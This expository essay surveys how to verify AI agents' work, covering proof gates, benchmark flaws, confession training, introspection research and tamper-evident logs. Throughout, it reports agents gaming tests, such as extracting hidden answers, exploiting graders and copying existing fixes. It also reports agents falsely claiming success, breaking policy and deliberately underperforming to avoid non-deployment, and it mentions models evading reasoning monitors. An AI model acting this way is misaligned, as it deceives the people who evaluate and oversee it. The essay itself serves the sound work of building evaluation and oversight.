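The git recovery gate has a different purpose. The project's version history could contain the experts' original proof, and a proof copied from there would be just as valid and protect Signal's users just as well. It wouldn't show that the agent can write such proofs, which was what Sun and colleagues wanted to establish. To enforce this rule, they had to examine the agent's commands as well as its files. (In the main run the original proofs weren't on the machine, so the gate was only an extra safeguard.)

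Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates catch only the kinds of failure someone thought to encode. The finished proof is also limited to what the contracts cover. It doesn't show, for example, that the code always takes the same time to run, so an attacker might still learn a secret key by timing it.

### Faithful to the statement or to the argument

A proof checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the one the author meant. Eigner and colleagues call checked work "statement-faithful" if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, hypotheses and conclusion, and "argument-faithful" if it also follows the author's reasoning.

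Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a proof that passed the check but did not faithfully translate the user's argument. They asked ChatGPT to put into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. Their proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the proof. The theorem is true, but the user could not tell from Lean's result that the original argument was wrong.

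Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's announced proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, because it uses a different infinite series. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the lemma and doesn't confirm it. The researchers don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the final theorem to be correct.

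How much this matters depends on the reader. Someone who only wants to know whether solutions can blow up can rely on the Lean proof, provided its final statement is the right one. A mathematician who wants to use the lemma or learn from the written argument still has to check the paper, because its account of how the theorem follows can be wrong even when the theorem is true.

A more careful specification helps, but no automatic procedure can guarantee that it matches the author's meaning. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the best-known problem that no algorithm can solve. In a particular case, though, the writer can often say at once which reading they meant. Eigner and colleagues therefore fix the list of claims before any tool runs, translate each piece of checked code back into plain language,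 and leave disputed readings to a person.

### Nothing found and nothing done

If an agent asked to review 40 files reports two faults, the user can check them, but a report of no faults leaves the user nothing to check, and its value depends on how many of the files the agent read.

Suppose there is an even chance that the project contains one fault, that the fault is equally likely to be in any file, and that the agent notices it whenever it reads that file. If the agent read all 40 files and found nothing, there is no fault. If it read only 15 and found nothing, the chance that there is a fault in the other 25 is:

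(0.5 × 25/40) / (0.5 × 25/40 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38

The report "no faults found" is the same in both cases, but in one the user can be certain and in the other the chance of a fault has only fallen from 50% to 38%.

Sometimes the user can ask for a proof instead of a review. A complete proof of the kind CryptoProver produces shows that every function in the library meets its contract. But reviewers also look for problems nobody has formally specified, such as a confusing design or a missing feature.

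Another option is to plant faults before the run. If the user hides known faults in ten files chosen at random, an agent that skips four files has about a 70% chance of missing at least one fault, by the same calculation as for ten random checks. Looking for these faults in the agent's results also gives evidence of whether the agent read the files. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent may find the planted faults with an automated search, or read a file and overlook its fault.

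A check can also pass when the agent did nothing. If the passenger's booking was already in the database, an agent that changes nothing leaves the database in the required state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test that counts an agent as successful if it returns nothing, although such an agent can't look up information or interpret ticket rules. Whether the agent made the booking doesn't matter to the passenger, but it does to a company that pays the agent for each booking. Comparing the database before and after the run solves most of the problem, and CryptoProver's admit count works this way. The comparison still doesn't show who made the change if other people or programs can also write to the database.

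The check also has to examine the state itself. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) gives a counterexample from MedAgentBench, which tests agents on clinical records. When an agent submits a change to a record, the software reports that the change went through. But no record changes, and the grader scores the agent's message. If the agent says it updated the record, it is wrong because of the software's false confirmation, and the grader can't detect the error.

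### Same result, different conduct

An agent can deliver what the user asked for and cause harm along the way. A score for the final result may not show the harm, and it also treats all failures alike. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error and gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of a project. The paper argues that nobody should rely on pass-or-fail scores unless someone has also analysed the logs, which record what the agent received, did and produced.

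Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how often agents break rules in runs that count as successes. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's policy. Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes were "corrupt", meaning, for example, that the agent had broken the policy, claimed an action it hadn't taken, or left the database correct but given the customer false information. No model completed more than 24% of tasks four times out of four without a violation.

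These percentages probably overstate the harm. Cao and colleagues also counted a success as corrupt if the agent ignored a customer's question, which is much less serious than an unauthorised refund. GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own, and some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. Even so, many of the violations are ones a company would want to know about and couldn't see in the final state of the database.

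Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, constructed a pair of runs to make the point without any statistics. In both, a travel agent program responds to a disruption and arrives at the same itinerary at the same price. In run A, it gets the required approval before buying a non-refundable ticket, reserves the money from a shared budget, and keeps the provider's confirmation that the trip is accessible. It closes the case only after an authorised reviewer has accepted the evidence. In run B, it buys the ticket without approval and temporarily commits more money than the budget allows. It copies an unverified claim about accessibility into the plan, and declares the trip complete while an obligation is still open. When different software takes over the task, the old software keeps its authority to act. Wang and colleagues summarise the pair as:

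Output(A) = Output(B), but Fulfilment(A) ≠ Fulfilment(B)

Both runs are invented, so they show that an agent can produce the same output without meeting its obligations, but not how often this happens.

A defender of the outcome view can reply that the two runs don't end in the same state. After run B, an obligation is still open, a program still has authority it should have lost, and there is no confirmation from the provider. A longer final checklist would catch all three, but it wouldn't catch the overcommitted budget, because the accounts balance again by the time the run ends. A final check can establish that an approval exists, but the rule requires approval before the purchase, so the verifier also needs reliable evidence of when each happened.

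### Results as evidence of skill

People often check a result to predict what the agent will do next time. For this purpose, it matters how the agent got the result, even if the result is perfect.

Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from several research groups. In a cybersecurity test, agents found the answers in write-ups posted online. Agents asked to research factual questions came across the test's dataset and copied from it. In SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, some could read a later version of the code that already fixed the bug. A user who only wanted that bug fixed would have no reason to complain, but copying the fix is little evidence of how the agent would handle a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

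Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug in one test understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%, and overly strict numerical tolerances in another understated Claude Opus 4.5's by 17%.

Kirgis and colleagues then analysed the logs of 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They scored each model by how reliably it could complete a task five times in a row. With the 25 faulty tasks removed, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks. The increase is partly due to their search method, which began with tasks that almost every agent failed, but they also checked each fault by hand. Deciding what counts as a fault also takes judgement.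 An earlier review by Amazon researchers agreed with theirs on 41 of the 50 tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues confirmed 23 of the 35 tasks that GPT-5 flagged as faulty.

In 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. An airline choosing between them would want to know this, although it could also find out by testing resistance to pressure separately.

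The difference between a result and the skill behind it can be very large. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they treat runs in which the model cheated:

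| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software, though METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

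The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. Counting runs with cheating as failures may understate what the model could have done honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting them as successes gives a figure far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI for its overall judgement that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

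Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 84 passes by five agents on a benchmark of professional tasks. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader would confirm the pass on the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent had made no serious false claim of success, and whether five repeat runs gave similar scores. Only 19 of the 84 passes met all four conditions. On a second benchmark, 42.2% of 180 passes did.

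The other 65 passes on the first benchmark may still be correct. Sediqin and colleagues rejected a pass if they couldn't rerun the grader or the repeat runs were inconsistent. Inconsistent runs are a reason to doubt that the agent will succeed next time, but they don't make the original output any worse.

The search for traceable work comes closer to supporting an exercise claim. A correct number earns the same score whether the agent computed it or typed it in without any calculation. Sediqin and colleagues looked for each correct value in the output of the agent's commands, the files it had read and the text it had typed. An agent can fool this method by making up a number and having a script print it, so that it looks like the output of a calculation.

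### How far a better specification goes

In many of these cases, a defender of the outcome view can fairly reply that the user checked for the wrong thing and should write a better specification. Seven of CryptoProver's eight gates are improvements of this kind, and correcting the faulty τ-bench tasks would be another. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) identified 24 tasks in the AutoLab benchmark that an agent could pass by a shortcut. In 19 of them, the cause was hidden state or a weakness in the evaluation software. The paper recommends keeping the verifier's files out of the agent's reach, generating fresh secret test data for every run, stopping agents from reusing anything from earlier runs, and checking the complete output.

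These repairs make the result harder to fake, whatever the agent's intentions. Reading the traces would have been less useful here, because several agents had solved the exposed tasks honestly, and their traces showed nothing wrong even though later agents could still use the shortcuts.

Kirgis and colleagues answer that nobody can foresee every shortcut, especially as tasks get longer and agents more capable. The experience of Sun and colleagues supports both sides. They wrote the gate against new axioms only after the agent had invented 11 of them, so their original specification was incomplete. But an audit of the finished proofs was enough to expose the axioms. The history helped to explain the problem. Every invented axiom that they traced came from a long session, so they also started each later attempt afresh.

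Some researchers check both the result and the trace. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. They can't access the held-out test data, and a separate agent computes the score with a standard program rather than the working agent's code. This is close to the independent check that the outcome view calls for, but another agent still inspects every trace for attempts to game the evaluation.

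Defenders of the outcome view also argue that any success counts, because an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown some ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. Defenders can partly answer this objection by retesting the agent on fresh tasks where the shortcut isn't available. Retesting is a sensible way to find out what an agent can do, but it doesn't reveal which earlier successes were genuine. Correcting the earlier scores requires the old traces, or at least the old outputs.

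A better specification also can't replace a history of the run when it includes requirements about what the agent does along the way. Requirements that the agent read all 40 files, get approval before it buys a ticket, or keep a confidential file away from other models are exercise claims. With a more precise specification, the verifier knows what to look for, but still can't tell from the finished review or the purchased ticket whether the agent complied. The verifier needs evidence from the run itself, or an agent whose self-report is reliable.

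## The view that agents can be made to report honestly

The easiest way to get evidence about an agent's run is to ask the agent, which took part in every step. It may also be able to supply information that no log contains. A list of tool calls can show that an agent opened 15 of 40 files and then stopped, but not whether it stopped because it lost track of the rest, judged them unimportant or expected nobody to check.

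This view doesn't require every report to be true. Doctors rely on tests that are sometimes wrong, because they know how often the tests are wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent skipped some files, and the agent reports that it read them all. If agents that read everything always say so, and agents that skipped files say so 80% of the time, the chance that this one skipped files is now:

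(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.17

The report has barely helped. The 80% is close to the rate that Smyth and colleagues found for closing messages after incomplete reviews. If training could cut that rate to 5%, the same report would reduce the chance that the agent skipped files from 20% to about 1.2%. No single report would be proof, but a company that receives thousands of them could rely on most of them. Someone would first have to measure the rate by comparing the same agent's reports on similar work with what it did.

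Admissions are useful even if no one has measured how often the agent admits its failures. If the agent says that it never opened file 12, the user can open it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that it is easier to verify one thing a model says it did wrong than to search its answer for everything that might be wrong.

### Confession training

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train for such admissions. The method has five steps:

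1. The model answers the user, and the usual training reward scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a "confession", which is a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, analyses whether it satisfied each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
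4. A separate reward model scores the report on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate and the uncertainties are covered.
5. Training applies this score only to the report, so nothing in the confession can raise or lower the reward for the answer.

Ordinary training combines many goals in one score, and a model can score higher by convincingly pretending to succeed than by admitting failure. Under the new scheme, a model that cheated on the task keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets another for admitting it. Barak and colleagues, who worked on the method at OpenAI, compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in.

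In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the sentences weren't those lengths. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed to meet the word counts.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke it into cheating, disobeying instructions, inventing facts or scheming. Averaged across the tests, the probability that the model failed to comply and then didn't confess was 4.4%.

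As defined, that figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well. A user needs to know what share of violations the model leaves unconfessed, which depends on how often it misbehaved. That share is 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the runs and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth. OpenAI says that the model is very likely to confess when it misbehaves, which fits the lower figure better.

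The false positive rate also matters, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include an average for it. Barak and colleagues report that even before confession training, when the bad behaviour in question hadn't occurred, the model usually said so or didn't bring it up.

They also compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. After the training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to list the behaviour as a failed objective and less likely to say it was unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. Either greater honesty or more careful checking could explain this change. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but not necessarily reasons to lie about it afterwards.

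Results on one test got worse after training. In this test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues regard most of these as borderline cases, but the model left out its motive, which is the hardest kind of information to get elsewhere.

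According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. This eases the worry about deception, but it doesn't help a user whose agent mistakenly believes it read file 12. OpenAI also stresses that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, and that the experiments used relatively little data and computing power. A confession covers only the model's last answer, while an agent's run may have hundreds of steps. The fixed format may also lead a model to answer its questions honestly but leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

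### What a model can tell about its own workings

An agent can say whether it opened file 12 without introspection, because its tool calls are usually still in its context and it can reread them. Any other model with the same text could do the same. But if the agent never wrote down why it stopped after 15 files, it has to draw on its internal activity or guess. Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can still access its internal activity from when it wrote the answer, including anything it never put into words. They don't yet know how much this access improves confessions.

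Experiments on introspection test whether models can report such activity at all. *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a technique called concept injection. The researchers recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, for a prompt in capital letters. They compared these with the activations for a control prompt to get a pattern that represents "all caps". They then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because they knew what they had injected, they could check the answer.

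Given an injected concept, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. With the best settings, it detected and named injected concepts about 20% of the time. A detection counted only if the model reported it before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't be reacting to its own words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a false detection rate of about zero for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The model missed weak injections and produced confused text when injections were strong. Even when a detection is correct, the model may invent details. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that calling an injected thought "overly intense" may be an embellishment of this kind.

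Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to asking an agent about a past act. The researchers made the model say "bread" in a conversation about a crooked painting, then asked whether it had meant to. It usually apologised and called the word an accident. When they repeated the test but injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason. Its answer therefore depended on a record of its earlier internal activity, as a useful account of its motives would have to. But the researchers had falsified that record, so the model's account was false.

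Later studies have questioned how much models can detect about an injection beyond its presence. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable point in the network, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections, but it never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". The models seemed to detect that something was unusual and then guess the concept.

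Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell an internal change from an odd prompt. They added trials in which the prompt's wording, rather than an injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish between the two. In other studies, models had predicted labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well, so the models may have worked out the labels from the text.

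A model may also mistake where a thought came from. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into six models that process images and text. Only Gemma-3-27B reliably identified them. It named 35% when shown a blank image, but only 3% when the image showed an unrelated object. It often reported stronger injections as things in the image. An agent that describes a file also has to distinguish what it read from what it supplied itself.

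### Knowledge of itself or of AI in general

An accurate self-description can still come from general knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models how often they would, for example, give in to a user's pushback or lie under pressure, and compared the answers with measured rates. The correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. It rose to 0.28 when the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points.

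Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found evidence to the contrary. They asked models to predict, for example, which word would come at a given position in their next reply, or which option they would choose in an ethical dilemma after thinking it over. On average, models predicted their own outputs better than other models did (p = 0.021). Both findings could be right, because the studies tested different things. Naphade and colleagues chose tasks on which different models give very different answers, so knowledge specific to a model was more useful for predicting its answers. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates of behaviour across many situations, and some of those rates hardly vary between models.

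Neither study asked models what they had done. An agent that can't predict how often it skips files may still describe a run accurately while the tool calls are in its context. Still, the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found is a reason for caution, because an honest answer to a question about skipped work may be unflattering.

### Training models to explain their own computation

Models that cannot report on their own computations can gain some of that ability through training. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal computations of eight open-weight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished real changes from sham ones with an AUC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet in two of the models the information was present, because a simple classifier that read their activations detected the changes with 95.8% and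 75.0% accuracy. A model trained to make this kind of report then correctly identified all 100 real changes and all 100 shams, including in directions absent from its training.

The eight models had at most 15 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better without training. The result suggests that a verifier with access to a model's activations could read them instead of asking the model.

Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which the models' task was closer to explaining a decision. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to weigh the features of a choice in randomly generated proportions, and the models then reported those proportions accurately. The researchers acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training, rather than observing how they made each decision. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models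 got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behaviour before training.

All these results are about capability. A model that can introspect in a laboratory may still answer a user's question about a particular run with a plausible guess. *Latent Introspection* (2026) defines introspection as a report that is causally connected to the internal state it describes and that third parties couldn't give without special access. Singh and colleagues also require the model to represent the state as its own. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. A verifier could still use such a rule if it were accurate.

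To find out whether an agent's stated reason for stopping came from its internal state, a researcher could restore the saved run at the moment when the user asked, alter the activations thought to represent the reason, leave the text unchanged, and ask again. The report depended on that state if the stated reason changes to match, and if a random alteration that disrupts the model equally doesn't have the same effect. Another model that sees only the text should also be unable to give the original reason. This test requires the model's weights, an exact copy of the run and a way to find the right activations, which is much harder for a decision to stop than for a word such as "bread". Even a successful test would show only where the report came from, not whether it was true, since the report in the bread experiment came from the model's internal state and was still false.

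### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text differs from a confession because the model produces it while working. In the example of the letter, the model wrote in its reasoning that exact word counts were hard to ensure and that it should approximate. A reader of the reasoning would have known not to trust the labels, even without a confession.

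An agent's written reasoning is stronger evidence when the agent admits to skipping work than when it claims to have done it. An agent that writes "I'll skip the remaining files" probably skipped them, but "I have now read every file" is another claim to check.

Barak and colleagues argue that training pushes a chain of thought only to be useful for the task. A model would then have little incentive to conceal things there, but also no incentive to make the account complete. Ferrara reviews some studies that found that stated reasoning misreported what had caused an answer, and another in which the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 contained politically sensitive information that its answers left out.

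A model's answer may be partly settled before it writes anything. Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without written reasoning, what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length. Its predictions matched its later choices much more closely than its immediate answers to the dilemmas did. The researchers warn that a model that can predict its own output might avoid wording that would alert someone monitoring its reasoning.

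Barak and colleagues tested how well an AI monitor did when given a model's confession, its chain of thought or both. In many of the tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though in some cases confessions helped. Some of these tests concerned whether something like a hint had influenced the answer, which confessions weren't designed to report. But confessions worked when the model used no chain of thought, so they may remain useful if future models reason in ways people can't read.

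### Rewarding what the grader can see

Confession training depends on a grader. If the grader can't distinguish a true report from a convincing false one, training may teach the model to write convincing reports, whether or not they are true. Mason and Anand's theorem describes the extreme case, in which supervisors see only text.

OpenAI replies that it is usually easier to give a truthful account with evidence than to invent a story that fools the grader. Barak and colleagues put this in terms of probabilities. Let a be the probability that the grader accepts a false report, and h the probability that it accepts an honest admission. Training then favours honesty whenever:

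h > a

So a grader can reward honesty even if it accepts half of the false reports, as long as it accepts more than half of the honest admissions.

To test this, OpenAI used a weak model that was bad at counting words to grade both the letters and the confessions. The model being trained learned to fool the grader with false labels, and the grader became worse at recognising letters that broke the rule. Meanwhile, the confessions improved until the model admitted nearly every failure. This is good evidence that a grader too weak to judge the work can still train honest reports about it. But a confession of wrong word counts points out the sentences to check, and even a weak grader can check those.

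Skipped files are a harder case. A grader that sees only text cannot check the claim "I read all 40 files", so *a* may be close to 1. An honest admission may score lower, perhaps because the grader misunderstands it. The model could also confess to a few small faults and leave out the large one.

Random audits can change this calculation. Suppose that in a fraction q of training runs, chosen after the agent has written its report, the grader compares the report with a software record of the tool calls. A report that passes earns 1, and a false report caught by an audit costs the model a penalty P. Honesty then pays better on average if:

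h > (1 − q)a − qP, so q > (a − h) / (a + P)

If the grader accepts 99% of false reports and 95% of honest admissions, auditing just over 4% of runs is enough, even without a penalty. If it accepts only half of honest admissions, the trainer has to audit about half of the runs, or about 10% with a penalty of 4. Auditing a small share of runs can therefore keep reports honest across all of them, provided that the grader accepts most honest admissions.

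These audits can verify only what the record covers, and logs don't record why an agent stopped reading. Trainers can give the agent a known motive, as in the test with the 50% threshold, but confessions got worse on that test. The calculation also applies only to training. Once people are using the agent, nothing rewards its reports, and a model that can tell ordinary work from audited training might be honest only during training.

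The disagreement is therefore about whether honesty learned under audit extends to claims that no audit covered. To test this, researchers could start with an agent that often overclaims, since an honest one would leave nothing to correct. They would train one copy with a grader that reads only the reports, and another with random audits of one kind of claim, such as which files it opened. They would then test both copies and the original on different claims, such as whether the agent ran a program's tests or copied its answer from the web. If the audited copy also made far fewer false reports about these, the case for trained reports would be much stronger. If it improved only on claims about opening files, the objection would stand.

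By the same arithmetic as for a run of successes, an agent would have to confess to all of 59 violations in such a test before researchers could be 95% confident that it leaves fewer than 5% unconfessed. Runs without violations don't count towards the 59, so the researchers need a record of every violation from a source the agent can't alter.

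## The view that records must be kept outside the agent's reach

A trainer who wants honest reports still needs a record that the agent can't alter to find out which reports are false. People who favour outside records argue that a verifier should rely on such a record directly and treat the agent's report as a summary to check against it.

Other fields settle questions about the past this way. An auditor who wants to know whether a customer paid an invoice checks the bank's statement as well as the company's own books, because the bank made its entry at the time and gains nothing from a false one. Each person who handles a blood sample in a criminal case signs for it, so the court doesn't depend on anyone's memory of where the sample has been. US brokers must keep books and records by law. *Proof of Execution*, a design from the company AlphaBitCore, is intended to meet those rules for AI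 agents. It notes that FINRA, which regulates brokers, first covered record-keeping for agents in an oversight report of December 2025.

The rule is that an agent may write the report but must not write the log. This works whether a report is false because the agent lied, lost track, or opened a document with hidden instructions that changed its behaviour without any visible change in the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, accept that an agent's own log is useful for monitoring, but say it can't give a third party nonrepudiation, meaning evidence that nobody can later deny.

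### A log with three entries

In the usual design, the agent can't open files or send messages itself. It sends each request to a gateway, a program that stands between the agent and its tools, passes the request on, and records both the request and the result. Suppose the log of a short review has three entries:

- e₁: the agent opened file 11, with a hash of the contents it received
- e₂: the agent opened file 12, with a hash of the contents it received
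- e₃: the agent sent its report to the user

Before the run, an independent service signs an opening statement that gives the session's identity, its start time and the kinds of action the log will cover. Call the hash of this statement ℓ₀. The gateway then computes a link for each entry from the entry itself and the link before it:

ℓ₁ = H(e₁ ∥ ℓ₀)

ℓ₂ = H(e₂ ∥ ℓ₁)

ℓ₃ = H(e₃ ∥ ℓ₂)

Here H is the hash function, and ∥ means the gateway joins the two pieces before hashing them. At the end of the session, the service signs ℓ₃. Keita and Homan use this construction for agent sessions. To check a log, a verifier recomputes the links from the start and compares the last one with the signed value.

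Suppose file 12 was confidential, and someone later wants to hide that the agent opened it:

| Change to the log | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 to name file 13 | ℓ₂ changes, so the last link differs from the signed ℓ₃ |
| Delete entry 2 | Entry 3 now follows ℓ₁ instead of ℓ₂, so the last link differs |
| Swap entries 2 and 3 | Both links change, so the last link differs |
| Cut off entry 3 | Every remaining link is correct, but the log ends at ℓ₂ and the service signed ℓ₃ |

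Without the signature, the chain would offer little protection. Someone who holds the whole log can edit entry 2 and recompute every later link in a fraction of a second, producing a new chain with no errors. Only the service's signed copy of ℓ₃ exposes the change. The verifier then knows that someone altered the log, but not where, because the only mismatch is at the end. Keita and Homan's definition requires the verifier to locate the altered entry, yet in their construction the service signs only the opening statement and the last link. The verifier could locate such a change only if the service also signed or stored the links in between.

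Detecting missing entries at the end of a log takes extra care. If the service signs only when the session closes, an operator who wants to hide entry 3 can switch off the machine before then and blame a crash. Signing after every entry doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can still present the log up to entry 2 with a genuine signature on ℓ₂. A verifier can guard against this by asking the service for its latest signature, or by rejecting any log that lacks a closing entry.

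### Receipts from a public log

A dishonest signing service could sign two versions of the same log and show one to the user and the other to an insurer. The service can make this detectable by publishing each signed hash in a public, append-only log.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published a standard for such logs in June 2026, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). It describes a "transparency service" that works much like a notary. Someone submits a signed statement, which may contain only a hash. The service checks the signature, applies its published rules for registration, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. Anyone can check the receipt offline. If the log is a Merkle tree, the receipt needs only three hashes for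 a log of eight statements and about 20 for a log of a million.

The standard requires that nobody can change, delete or reorder statements, and that everyone with access to the log sees the same sequence. A receipt alone doesn't establish that everyone sees the same sequence, because a dishonest service could keep two logs and issue valid receipts from each. Readers therefore have to compare what they see, and if the two logs conflict, the service's own signatures prove that it cheated.

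Website security already uses this method. Browsers use certificates to confirm a website's identity. The organisations that issue these certificates submit them to public logs, where anyone can look for any that shouldn't have been issued.

### Agent nonrepudiation

A log is useful only if people agree on what it has to prove. Keita and Homan define "agent nonrepudiation" relative to a designation D, a rule that selects which actions need an entry, such as tool calls, file writes, messages or the starting of subagents. For each of these actions, the log must make it impossible to get away with three kinds of false claim after the session:

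- Existence: nobody can deny that the action happened or that this agent performed it.
- Content: nobody can claim that the action had other inputs or outputs than those in the log.
- Order: nobody can claim that the action happened at a different point in the session.

"Nobody" includes the agent and its operator. The service signs D before the session starts, so an operator can't later narrow D to exclude an embarrassing kind of action.

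Each entry names the agent that acted, and an entry for starting a subagent also names the subagent. A verifier can therefore tell which agent started which, and which of them opened a confidential file, even if several worked in parallel.

Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no action covered by D may take effect before its entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this requirement, because a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry.

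This requirement is hard to combine with the guarantee about content, because an entry made before an action can't include its result. When the agent reads a file, the gateway can record the contents before passing them on. But an email has already left by the time the mail server replies, so the gateway needs one entry for the request and another for the reply. If it crashes between the two, no one can tell from the log whether the email was sent.

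### The requirements for experiments

The definition for agents grew out of Keita and Homan's proposal for research papers, which sets six requirements for any system that records experiments:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Passivity | The observer doesn't change the computation |
| Data blindness | The observer never has access to the dataset |
| Execution-binding | The record ties the reported numbers to one run, with hardware activity that fits it |
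| Tamper-evidence | Changing any field, even one character of the output, invalidates the signature |
| Author-key separation | An independent service holds the signing key, and the author doesn't |
| Independent verifiability | Anyone can check the record with a public key, without trusting the author |

Separating the keys matters most. The key has to be out of reach of both the agent and its operator, since the operator may have more reason than the agent to rewrite the log.

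Keita and Homan built a tool called K-Veritas to meet these requirements. A researcher types a short command in front of the usual one. K-Veritas then captures what the script prints, hashes the source files before and after the run, and samples processor, memory and graphics card use every second. At the end it reduces everything to a 64-character hash and sends only the hash to the signing service. One published record covers a run of 2 hours and 23 minutes that trained a small language model. It includes the final losses, 7,200 hardware samples and a count of 128 files read.

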